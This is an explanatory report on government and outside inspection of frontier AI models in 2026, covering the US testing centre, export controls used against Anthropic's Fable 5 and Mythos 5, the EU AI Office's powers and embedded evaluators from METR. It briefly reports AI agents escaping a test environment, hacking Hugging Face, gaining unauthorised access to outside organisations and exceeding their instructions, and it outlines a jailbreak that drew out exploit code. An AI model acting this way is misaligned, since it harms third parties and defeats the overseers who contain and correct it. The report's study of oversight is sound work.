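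Burns's replacement, Chris Fall, resigned on 20 July after three months. A Commerce official told Axios that the appointment had always been temporary (*Scoop*, 2026), while Quartz (2026) noted that the department gave no reason for the departure. Khanna's letter refers in one place to Fall's resignation and in another to Fall as "ousted". Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, took over as acting director. The department expected to name a successor within weeks but had not filled the post by November.

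The centre also lacked influence when it had a director. Transformer reports that the centre appears to have tested an Anthropic model days before the government forced the company to withdraw it, and that the results seem to have had little effect on the decision.

### Reporting to the White House

In October 2026 the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cites the technology publication The Information. A senior Commerce official said that Lutnick had invited the two men six months earlier to help manage the centre. In November two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

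Critics fear that the White House could change or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, said she hoped nonpartisan or bipartisan experts would make such policy. The critics can cite Cairncross's role in stopping the centre's reports in June. His office was also behind the September request to withhold models from Britain.

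Others think the move could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. A White House official told The Information that coordination problems with the Commerce Department had shown the need to bring the centre's leaders closer to the people who decide AI policy. The argument is reasonable, given how little the centre's tests counted in June. The British institute also has close ties to the head of government. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, advises the prime minister on AI, yet the institute still publishes results that embarrass developers.

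The British example suggests that an inspector can work near the people in power without being silenced, provided they let it publish. In Washington, the critics had the better evidence by November, since the reports had not resumed and the allocation was still $10 million. The White House can ask for more money, but Congress has to appropriate it. Outsiders also can't tell who can order a change to a finding when the arrangement is informal.

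### Weakness towards companies and towards the government

A company can weaken the centre by withholding a model, leaving the model's safeguards on during tests or ending its agreement. The administration can weaken it by replacing the director, stopping the reports or ignoring the results. Bank examiners face only interference from above. The law gives them access to every bank, but their superiors can still make it harder for them to issue a demand.

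Congress has considered bills that address each problem. The AI Security and Innovation Act would write the centre's duties into law and raise its funding to $20 million, the most that House spending rules allowed. This would make it harder for an administration to abolish or redirect the centre. The centre would largely continue its present work, which depends on companies' consent.

The Great American AI Act, a draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would do more to oversee the companies. It would authorise $100 million and have the centre license independent auditors. Every frontier developer would need a licensed auditor but could ignore the auditor's recommendations. Transformer reported in July 2026 that the draft had almost no chance of advancing as a whole in that Congress, partly because most Democrats thought it would override too many state laws.

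In 2026 the administration did the centre more visible harm than the companies did. Five developers agreed to early testing, and one of them asked for a stronger centre. But a developer risks little by agreeing to a test when the public never sees the result and the officials who decide on releases may disregard it. In the first section's inequality, q is the chance that anybody acts on a finding, and it was low. If a future administration let the centre publish freely and took its findings seriously, q would rise, and some companies might want to withhold their models from the centre. They could lawfully do so unless Congress made access compulsory.

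## Export controls and the 2026 US pre-release framework

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an order inviting AI developers to let the government examine their most capable models before release. Ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models that were already in use. Participation was still formally voluntary, but developers now knew that officials could take a model off the market in an evening. But Anthropic had already let the government test its safeguards, so the sanction was not a punishment for refusing access.

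### What the June order asks for

The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), also known as Executive Order 14409, gave officials 60 days to develop classified tests of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers signals intelligence, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". The order also called for a voluntary framework with three steps:

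1. A developer asks the government whether a model it is working on is covered.
2. If so, the developer gives the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners".
3. The developer and the government choose those partners together, partly to help protect critical infrastructure.

The 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, so the public may wait longer. They are also a maximum, so a developer could offer three days and still take part.

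The order sets no penalty for companies that stay out of the framework. It states that nothing in the section on frontier models authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Another clause preserves agencies' powers under existing laws, so the order does not rule out blocking a model. The order also gives companies no rights that they could enforce in court.

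The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned that the scheme would miss risks if large developers declined to take part, the criteria were too narrow or the review was too short. It added that holding sensitive details about models would make federal computer systems a target. The classified tests cover only cyber capabilities, so a model would not qualify merely because it could help somebody make a biological weapon.

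The table shows what followed.

| Date in 2026 | The government | The developers |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | – | Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to selected partners |
| 12 June | Bars foreign nationals from using either model | Anthropic switches both off for everyone |
| 26 June | Allows some American organisations to use Mythos 5 again | OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 to a small group, at the government's request |
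| 30 June | Lifts the controls on both models | Anthropic announces new safeguards and commitments |
| 1 July | – | Anthropic restores public access to Fable 5 |
| 8 July | Reportedly approves a broad launch of GPT-5.6 | – |
| 3 August | Announces that the voluntary framework is complete | – |
| 9 October | Says that AI companies must report security incidents | Anthropic publishes a report on several incidents |

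### How the Commerce Department withdrew two models

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model. Fable 5 has strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos 5 has fewer and went only to partners working on cyber defence. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the directive arrived at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June. It required Anthropic to suspend access for foreign nationals anywhere, including those on its own staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers.

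The government published neither the directive nor its legal basis. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) concluded that the Commerce Department most likely relied on a 2018 export control law, which lets it privately notify a company by letter that a particular activity needs an export licence. The department has regularly sent these letters to American chip firms about specific Chinese customers. Under American export law, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can also count as an export, which would explain why the directive covered Anthropic's employees. Just Security considered this type of letter familiar but the directive's breadth unprecedented.

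Anthropic says the letter did not explain the security concern in any detail. The company understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the concern to a report by researchers at Amazon. They had prompted the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them.

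Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could write the exploit, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. If these results are right, withdrawing Fable 5 did very little to limit what attackers could do. But Anthropic, the company being inspected, ran the tests itself, and the government has published nothing that would confirm or contradict them.

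Officials may have worried less about those particular vulnerabilities than about what else the technique could unlock. By Anthropic's account, Mythos 5 was better than any other model at finding and exploiting software flaws, and Fable 5 was the same model with filters. A way around the filters was therefore worth investigating urgently. It is less clear why a worldwide withdrawal had to come first, unless officials had evidence that they did not share.

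### Whether inspection findings played any part

In the weeks before the launch, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute, private testers and Anthropic's own teams spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic, none found a universal jailbreak. The government then acted on a report from Amazon, a business partner of Anthropic that was not one of the inspectors. Neither Anthropic's account nor anything the government has published links the withdrawal to a finding by the testing centre.

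Inspectors may have had more influence on the restoration. The testing centre tried both the old safeguards and the new ones, and Anthropic says the centre's researchers agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If the centre thought the old safeguards were strong, its finding also supports Anthropic's complaint that the withdrawal was unnecessary. But officials had told the centre that month to stop publishing, so the public has only Anthropic's account of the centre's conclusions.

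Cyber Security News (2026) reports that Commerce gave different reasons in its letter lifting the controls, citing Anthropic's promises to cooperate and a new assessment of the risk that the models would reach the wrong people. The centre's tests may have contributed to that assessment. Even so, Anthropic seems to have got the controls lifted by negotiating with the department, and there was no announced test it had to pass.

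### What each side conceded

Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 per cent of the time, but it also blocks harmless requests from programmers more often. For future models that advance abilities relevant to national security, Anthropic promised the government expanded early access to the model and its safeguards. It also promised staff to work alongside the evaluators, computing power for their tests and prompt warning of serious jailbreaks. According to the Commerce letter, the company will also work with the government on how it releases current and future models.

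In return, the department withdrew the controls, but it reserved the right to impose them again if Anthropic broke its commitments or if circumstances changed. The second condition is very broad, so the government can take back what it conceded, even though Anthropic's concessions extend to models it has not yet built.

This is more than the testing centre's agreements were known to guarantee, and is the best evidence that coercion can improve an inspector's access. Some of it would probably have happened anyway. Anthropic had worked with government testers for nearly two years, and says its commitments combine that work with new proposals.

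### The limited release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June, but instead gave it to a small group of partners and told the government who they were. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, calling this "bad news" and attributing it to a government request. The broad launch reportedly got a "green light" 12 days later.

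According to RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), OpenAI objected to such a process becoming "the long-term default" but complied, thinking that cooperation was the best way to reach wider release. No directive to OpenAI like Anthropic's has come to light. But the government making the request had shut down a competitor's models two weeks earlier, and those models were still unavailable to the public. OpenAI also had a contract with the Defense Department to protect. Outsiders cannot tell how much each of these considerations influenced OpenAI, or whether anything inspectors found during the 12 days affected the approval.

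### A finished framework that nobody may read

The White House announced on 3 August that the voluntary framework was complete. Wang (2026), in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*, reported that the White House had not released the document, the test measures or a start date. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, the tests assess a model's offensive cyber abilities before public release. An official said talks on next steps were under way.

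Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the large developers had read the framework's rules in a preview that mostly excluded open-source developers. A coalition of groups from the left and right called for the framework's publication. It was still unpublished when CBS News (2026) reported on it on 10 September, and the Center for American Progress said the White House was refusing to release it.

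There are good reasons to keep test questions secret, as the testing centre does with some of its own, but those reasons do not apply to the review procedure. Without revealing any questions, the government could publish which kinds of developer should take part, how long a review lasts and how a company can dispute a result. In *The Many Open Questions*, an article published on 13 October by the legal publication Lawfare, Conner (2026) points out that the framework was still unpublished and that outsiders did not know which models it covered or whether it stopped developers from sharing them with foreign governments. The British institute had lost access for several weeks over the issue of foreign sharing.

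### The duty to report security incidents

In October the administration added a demand it did not call voluntary. Anthropic had told the State Department that a model it was testing had submitted 20 visa applications through a public web form, one in May and 19 in August. The department processed none of them, and an official said the model had not compromised any of the department's systems.

The next day the White House's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, announced that all AI companies must disclose and repair security incidents involving their models. Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) broke the story in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*. Aydogan (2026) reports in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* that the task force called the requirement a national security obligation but specified no penalty or means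 of enforcement.

The legal basis is unclear. Aydogan's account mentions no statute, and a White House task force cannot normally create a legal duty for private companies by issuing a statement. Anthropic, however, promised Commerce in June that it would report security risks, and the department can reimpose export controls if it doesn't. Other developers face only the possibility that officials will find some similar power to use against them.

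Incident reports could help inspectors a lot, since pre-release tests may miss what a model does months later. But the government depends on the company to notice an incident and admit it. The visa applications became known because Anthropic reported them. If officials respond to honest reports with unexplained sanctions, companies will have a reason to look less carefully for incidents.

### Whether this is licensing in practice

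Adam Conner, who wrote the Lawfare article, also wrote the earlier piece for the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning policy institute where Conner is a vice president. That piece makes the case for calling this a licensing system. Conner accepts that no single step created one, but argues that together the steps let the administration decide what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it. In Conner's account, export controls on one company then act as a threat to the others, even though the order describes participation as voluntary.

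The argument does not depend on Conner's politics. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, had already argued in June that the order amounted to compulsory preapproval, and cited Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 as proof.

The two cases support much of this. Anthropic needed the government's permission, in the form of an export licence, to serve foreign customers, and OpenAI waited for approval that no known law required. In September an official described early American testing as the policy for every new frontier model. Conner's claim that the withdrawal contradicted the order is less convincing, because the order only stated that it did not create a licensing power, and Commerce apparently used an older one.

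There is not enough evidence to call it a general system. No leading developer is known to have launched a model against the government's wishes, so the consequences of doing so are unknown. The public has also seen no application procedure or formal refusal. The arrangement gives developers less security than a licence would. A licensed company can usually rely on its licence until it breaks the conditions, but Anthropic lost its models three days after launch, despite weeks of testing with the government.

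### The threat and who controls it

A credible threat can stop developers from walking away from the testing centre, as they have been able to do since it opened. China, for example, admitted American audit inspectors once its companies faced a trading ban. The power to stop a release also matters if a test finds something dangerous, because a report alone may come too late.

But the trading ban had a known trigger, audit firms closed to inspectors, and a known remedy, opening them to inspection. In June the government punished a company that had allowed access. This raises S, the penalty for a finding in the first section's inequality, and makes access less attractive. The punishment encourages access only if developers expect a worse penalty for refusing (R), and officials have never said what that penalty would be. A developer might reasonably decide to take part in the tests and show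 as little as it can.

The lack of a published standard makes this worse. PYMNTS reports that Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, called the approvals an "almost vibes-based system" and blamed a failure to hire experts in advance. Anthropic argued that if the government recalled a model for every narrow jailbreak, developers could hardly release anything. It has proposed scoring a jailbreak by four measures: how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily others can find it. On Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score very low on the first measure. The proposal comes from companies that would be judged by it, but officials have offered no public alternative.

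A company that disagrees with a decision has few ways to challenge it. The order creates no enforceable rights. If Commerce used the 2018 law, the decision is exempt from the usual rules for challenging a federal agency in court, although a constitutional challenge remains possible. Anthropic complied and negotiated.

Secrecy also makes favouritism hard to rule out. The Defense Department had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in February, during a dispute over military uses of its models. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the withdrawal "arbitrary" and raised the suspicion that the administration was using the law against a company it disliked. Anthropic's finding that competing models could do the same fits that suspicion. But the government restricted OpenAI's next model two weeks later and lifted Anthropic's controls fairly quickly, which both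 count against it. Anthropic also had the model that was best at hacking, which is reason enough to treat it differently. Just Security noted that Commerce could settle much of the speculation by explaining the threat and what a developer must do to remove it.

The agencies that test the models also do not control the sanction. The order gives the NSA the main role in classified testing and Commerce only a consultative one, yet Commerce restricted Anthropic's models. Even Commerce's testing centre is not known to have influenced the withdrawal. A developer in this position has more to gain from persuading the commerce secretary than from satisfying the testers.

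### Proposals for outside assessors and a court test

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it, with no outside body to catch mistakes. It proposes that the Defense Department appoint outside assessors from federally funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. These centres already have secure buildings and technical staff, and they do not depend on money from developers because their government contracts restrict outside work. Federal agencies would still make the final decision.

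The federation also wants the National Institute of Standards and Technology to publish criteria for trusted partners. Currently, a power company refused early access to a model cannot find out why, and one given access has no way to show that it earned it.

Outside assessors would make the NSA's errors of technical judgment more likely to be noticed. They would help less against political pressure, because the research centres depend on the Defense Department, which includes the NSA and has its own dispute with Anthropic. They would not have changed what happened in June, because the government acted under export law, and the federation's assessors would decide only whether the voluntary framework covers a model.

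Anthropic has asked for a law that lets the government block a model. In its June statement, it accepted that the government should be able to stop an unsafe release through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". In October, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Under the draft, the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). The draft would not require evaluators to have a licence.

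A court hearing would provide the public standard and the independent judge that were missing in June. On the evidence Anthropic has described, the government would almost certainly have lost. But the standard is so high that a worrying test result might seldom meet it. Evaluators usually find that a model could help with an attack under certain conditions, which does not show that a catastrophe is imminent. If anyone can act as an evaluator, a developer can also hire a lenient one. The Great American AI Act would at least make developers use auditors licensed by the testing centre.

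Safety advocates called Anthropic's draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress. They also objected because it would override some state laws. Anthropic said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite it.

Conner proposes a middle course. Congress would let the executive restrict a model temporarily, subject to compulsory disclosure and court review. Officials could still act on an alarming report the same evening, as they did in June, but they would have to publish their reasons and defend them before a judge. The inspectors' findings would become evidence in that case, which would make them harder for the government to ignore.

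## The European AI Office and a legal right to inspect

The European Commission, the EU's executive, can demand access to an AI model and fine a developer that refuses. Britain's institute and the American testing centre have no such legal right. The Commission has had these powers since 2 August 2026 and works through its AI Office. In the first four months it sent developers questions, but nothing public shows that it examined a model.

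### What the AI Act allows

The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets separate rules for general-purpose AI models. Developers must document the models they sell in the EU and follow copyright rules. Developers of the most advanced models must also notify the Commission, assess and reduce "systemic risks", meaning large-scale harms, and keep the models secure. A model is in this category if its training took more than 10^25 calculations, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*.

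These duties began on 2 August 2025, a year before the Commission could enforce them. Models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* explains that an amending law of July 2026 postponed the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027. The amending law did not change the inspection powers or their starting date.

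Under Article 91, the Commission can ask a developer for the documents the Act requires and for any other information it needs to judge compliance. The request must state its purpose and set a deadline. The AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer first.

Article 92 lets the Office evaluate the model itself, through an interface or "further appropriate technical means", including source code. It must first consult a board of representatives from the member states. The Office can evaluate a model if the documents are not enough to judge compliance, or to investigate a systemic risk. The second ground is broad, but the Office still needs a reason to look, whereas an American bank examiner can look at any time.

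An inspector could learn little from source code without the weights. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since 10 August, lets the European Commission ask for the weights, the computers that host the model, and every level of access that the developer's own employees have. The Commission can set a minimum speed, so a developer cannot comply by offering an interface too slow for testing. It can also make the developer switch off logging, which would otherwise show the company what the inspectors were looking for. No voluntary arrangement in Britain or the United States is known to guarantee this much.

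The Commission can appoint outside experts to carry out an evaluation. It must consider whether they share owners, staff or resources with the developer, and whether they had a contract with any developer in at least the previous 12 months. The developer can object to an expert, but the Commission decides. Many people who know how to test frontier models have worked with developers, so a strict reading of the independence criteria could leave very few candidates.

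If an evaluation raises serious concern about a systemic risk, the Commission can request under Article 93 that the developer take safety measures, or that it restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The developer may instead offer commitments, which the Commission can make binding. In an emergency, the detailed rules let the Commission keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings. The Commission could then act as quickly as the American action against Anthropic in June, but it would need a preliminary finding that the developer had broken the Act.

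*Article 101* sets the maximum fine at 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) estimates that 3 per cent would exceed €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company. The same maximum applies to breaking a safety duty, withholding documents, ignoring a requested measure and refusing access to a model. Article 101 does not contain the lower limit of 1 per cent that Christoph gives for refusals. The developer has at least 21 days to answer the Commission's preliminary findings, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

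The Commission also makes the final decision on publication. In proceedings that may end in a fine, it must protect business secrets, but it can publish material that a developer calls confidential if the interest in disclosure is stronger. The developer has a week to object, and the Commission can then overrule the objection, according to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

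### The Code of Practice on outside evaluators

The Act makes developers evaluate their most advanced models but does not require them to use outside evaluators. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice partly fills this gap. The code is a voluntary tool for complying with the Act, drafted by independent experts and published on 10 July 2025, according to Sidley's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

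In the safety and security chapter, signatories promise to have qualified independent evaluators test their models for systemic risks. They can skip this if the model is at least as safe as one already assessed, or if they have searched and found no suitable evaluator. They also promise to give outside evaluators free access, after release, to the most capable version of the model, its chain of thought and a version with the fewest safeguards. Models similar to safe ones are again exempt. Signatories promise not to sue evaluators who test in good faith and publish their findings. They can delay publication, but normally by no more than 30 business days.

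The value of the first promise depends on who counts as a qualified evaluator. The European Commission has been consulting experts on the independence and qualifications evaluators should have. Until it decides, a developer has some freedom to choose an undemanding evaluator or to conclude that no suitable one is available.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI are among the signatories. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code went beyond the Act.

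The Act binds Meta as much as the others, and the Commission can inspect its models in the same way. Signing mainly changes how a developer shows that it complies. The Commission has promised signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty, while companies that don't sign can expect more requests for information, and more detailed ones. The Commission must also take a signatory's commitments into account when it sets a fine. These rewards are modest, and Meta evidently valued them less than its freedom to decide how to comply.

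### Staff and reliance on developers

The AI Office has more than 140 staff. Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members* that over 40 of them work in its AI safety unit, most with technical backgrounds. The British institute has more than twice as many technical staff as this unit, though it has no law to enforce. Christoph cites a report by the group Pour Demain that called for at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

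A Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts supports the Office. Its members include the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and Miles Brundage, lead author of *Frontier AI Auditing*. The panel can warn the Office of a systemic risk, and the Commission can appoint panel members to carry out an evaluation without a separate call for candidates. But most members have academic jobs, according to the European Commission, so they can't replace permanent staff. A staff of forty can write good questions and read the answers, but would find it much harder to make good use of employee-level access to several developers' models.

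The Office also depends on the developers' own judgments. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*, points out that developers decide what "safe" means, which test results are conclusive and when to stop testing. Nothing requires them to disclose that they made these choices. Martino Lena proposes a public list of such choices, which would show what each developer decided without requiring a particular choice. Bank examiners face a similar difficulty when a bank designs the model that measures its risk. Under Article 91, the Commission could ask about a developer's choices, but it first has to know that they were made, and a common list would help with that. Hungary has proposed going further by placing EU safety teams inside the companies.

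Insiders may tell the Office what a developer leaves out. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) describes a confidential channel for whistleblowers and a complaints procedure for companies that build products on another developer's model.

### What the Office has asked for

The European Commission held informal "technical compliance dialogues" with developers for a year before it could enforce the rules. It still prefers to begin with these talks and uses its formal powers when they are not enough.

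The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026 under the title "Simple request for information", according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of technology, would not name the recipients, but she said in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* that the Commission wanted to know how developers protected their models from theft and monitored their use. The Commission also asked how much access they gave outside evaluators and what they did with outsiders' safety recommendations. More than 30 companies received separate questions about copyright. Euractiv adds that if a developer ignores a request, the Commission can send another, and the developer then risks a fine.

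The requests followed two incidents that summer. An OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. An Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Brando Benifei, who had helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company's blog post.

Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on 14 October that the EU was investigating both companies. According to the summary in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), each had volunteered documents, but the Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) notes that Virkkunen confirmed that day that the Office had sent requests about security, outside evaluation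 and monitoring, but did not name the companies. The August letters covered these topics, so Euronews may have been describing the same requests.

By early December 2026, no answers were public, and there was no public evidence that any developer had refused a request, that the Office had evaluated a model under Article 92, or that the Commission had begun proceedings for a fine. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that on 16 November the Office updated the Act's Advisory Forum on its enforcement work.

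Four months is too little time to conclude that the Office will never use its stronger powers. Under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, the Commission opened proceedings against X within months but fined nobody in those early cases during the first year.

### Models in testing or kept inside a company

The Act covers developers that place a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever they are based (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). It generally exempts research, testing and development before release. The table shows the extent of the powers.

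| Where the model is | Can the Commission inspect it? |
|---|---|
| On sale in the EU | Yes, if it has one of the grounds in Article 92 |
| In testing before release | The developer must notify the Commission of an advanced model, but the Commission says it will not enforce the Act at this stage |
| Escaped from testing, with effects in the EU | The Commission says yes, some lawyers say no |
| Used only inside the company | Probably not in most cases |
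| On sale only outside the EU | No |

A Commission official told Euronews that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, called it "a bit of a stretch" to treat an escaped agent as one a company had put into service.

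Scannell has the stronger argument on the wording, because the Act's scope depends on what a company offers in Europe, and a company whose model escapes has not offered it there. The Commission has a better argument from the Act's purpose, since an escaped model can harm Europeans even if nobody sold it to them. The Office may be able to get some answers without winning this dispute, because OpenAI and Anthropic both sell other models in Europe and it can ask how they secure those. Constantin reports that the Office's questions cover whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

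The Office has more difficulty inspecting a model that never leaves the company. An explanatory passage in the Act excludes models used only for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A developer could therefore use its most capable model for its own research for months before the Office had a clear right to examine it. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that Anthropic has said it is giving AI a growing share of its development work.

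This also means the Act does not give the Office access to models for testing before launch, which developers sometimes give British testers voluntarily.

### Delaying or skipping a European release

A developer can keep a model away from the Office by not selling it in Europe. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, got access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 three months after selected partners did, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026). Anthropic had earlier offered ENISA access to a Mythos model, and nothing public suggests that the Commission used its legal powers to obtain Mythos 5. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 only to American organisations at launch.

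There is no evidence that either delay was an attempt to avoid the Act. American export controls had stopped foreigners from using Mythos 5 in June, and the Commission responded that the controls "should not be discriminatory" (Euronews, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*, 2026). But these cases show that a developer can sell most of its models in Europe and hold back the one that inspectors would most like to see. It would lose only that model's European sales, which are probably small for a specialist cybersecurity tool.

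### Pressure from Washington

Virkkunen has acknowledged American opposition to international regulation of AI and says the EU will keep enforcing its rules. Others in Brussels seem more hesitant. Uuk summarises a New York Times report that the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, and her colleagues had not decided whether to regulate AI more heavily, given the possible economic and geopolitical harm. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament and an ally of von der Leyen, said enforcement was "not on the level" he would like.

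This is evidence of caution, but the small staff and worries about European competitiveness could explain it as well as American pressure could. The Commission did question American companies. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that a spokesman said on 11 September that the Commission could recall models "in extreme cases". But requests for information are a mild test of its resolve, especially as the US Federal Trade Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic its own demands about safety incidents in October. Taking a leading American model off the European market would be far more likely to provoke the US government.

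### How expensive it is to refuse

The EU accounts for roughly a sixth of the world economy, so few developers would want to abandon it. China opened its audit firms to inspection when its companies stood to lose a large market, which suggests that developers will let the Office in too. This pressure is strongest for models with many European customers.

A hypothetical example shows how far the fine alone would encourage a developer to cooperate. A developer has a worldwide turnover of €20 billion, including €5 billion from Europe, and could be fined up to €600 million for refusing access. If it has nothing to hide, cooperating almost certainly costs less. But suppose it knows of a serious fault and thinks there is a one in five chance that an inspection would cost it a year of European sales. Its expected loss from cooperating is then €1 billion, so it does better to refuse and pay the fine.

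The Commission could change this calculation by requesting the withdrawal of any model it is not allowed to inspect. Article 93 appears broad enough, since it allows such a request where "necessary and appropriate". But the penalty for ignoring the request, under Article 101, is another fine, which the Commission can choose whether to impose. The American trading ban on Chinese companies was automatic after a set number of years, which left officials much less room to back down.

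## Outside evaluators working inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In October 2026 Anthropic began giving six people from METR much the same access as its own employees. METR is a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do on their own, and outside assessors with this kind of access are called embedded evaluators. METR works inside Anthropic by invitation, whereas the European Commission can demand employee-level access by law. A month after METR's work at Anthropic began, OpenAI signed narrower agreements with METR and three other assessors.

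### Why the companies invited evaluators in

Outside evaluators used to test mainly the finished version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models deceive their developers, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that this misses much of what can go wrong. It points out that a company may use a model internally long before selling it, and that the model could already do harm then, for instance by tampering with its successor's training. Some risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as how staff respond when a model misbehaves. The OpenAI agent that hacked Hugging Face in the summer came from a much earlier stage of development, so no test of a final model could have caught it.

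In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned that AI systems were doing more and more of the work of creating their successors, and urged AI companies to slow down. Anthropic committed that month to stronger outside assessment. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes embedded evaluators as the first step in the plan that Amodei and other company leaders put forward. A company has more reason to slow down if it can tell whether its competitors are slowing down too, and evaluators who see several companies' training records could help establish that.

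Sam Altman responded on 12 September by pledging that OpenAI would also give embedded evaluators employee-level access (Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*). Anthropic and OpenAI also promised to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. That promise is weaker than Amodei's and Altman's because a company could keep it by hiring an auditor and showing them very little.

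Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company wants to be publicly accountable for its decisions but can't publish everything relevant to them. Some of the information could help malicious actors, and some is commercially sensitive, such as details of training and computing power. Outside evaluators can read this information and tell the public what they conclude. Anthropic wants them to understand its systems about as well as the company does.

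The company also had more self-interested reasons to open up. Since late August, new cases of AI agents exceeding their instructions had come to light every week or two, strengthening calls for independent checks. The EU's AI Office had just asked developers how much access they gave outsiders. A frontier developer that kept everybody out in October 2026 would have attracted more suspicion than a year earlier, even though no law required it to let anyone in.

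### What METR may see and publish at Anthropic

*Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) reports that the six METR staff have laptops from Anthropic, space in its offices and internal tools roughly matching those of the company's own risk assessment teams. It also reports that Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with them as they would with colleagues who work on alignment. Anthropic compared the arrangement to the resident examiners whom regulators place in the largest banks, according to the same article, but those examiners have a legal right to be there.

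METR publishes its own assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, and Anthropic cannot veto them. Anthropic can make METR redact information before publication, but only in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, confidential legal advice and details of model architecture. METR can tell readers whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what was removed.

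METR had less freedom under its earlier agreements. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) explain that Anthropic could have blocked their review or redacted any part of it. The company did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions after showing it a draft. But a reviewer who knows that the company can suppress the whole document may soften it before anyone asks, and giving up the veto removes that incentive.

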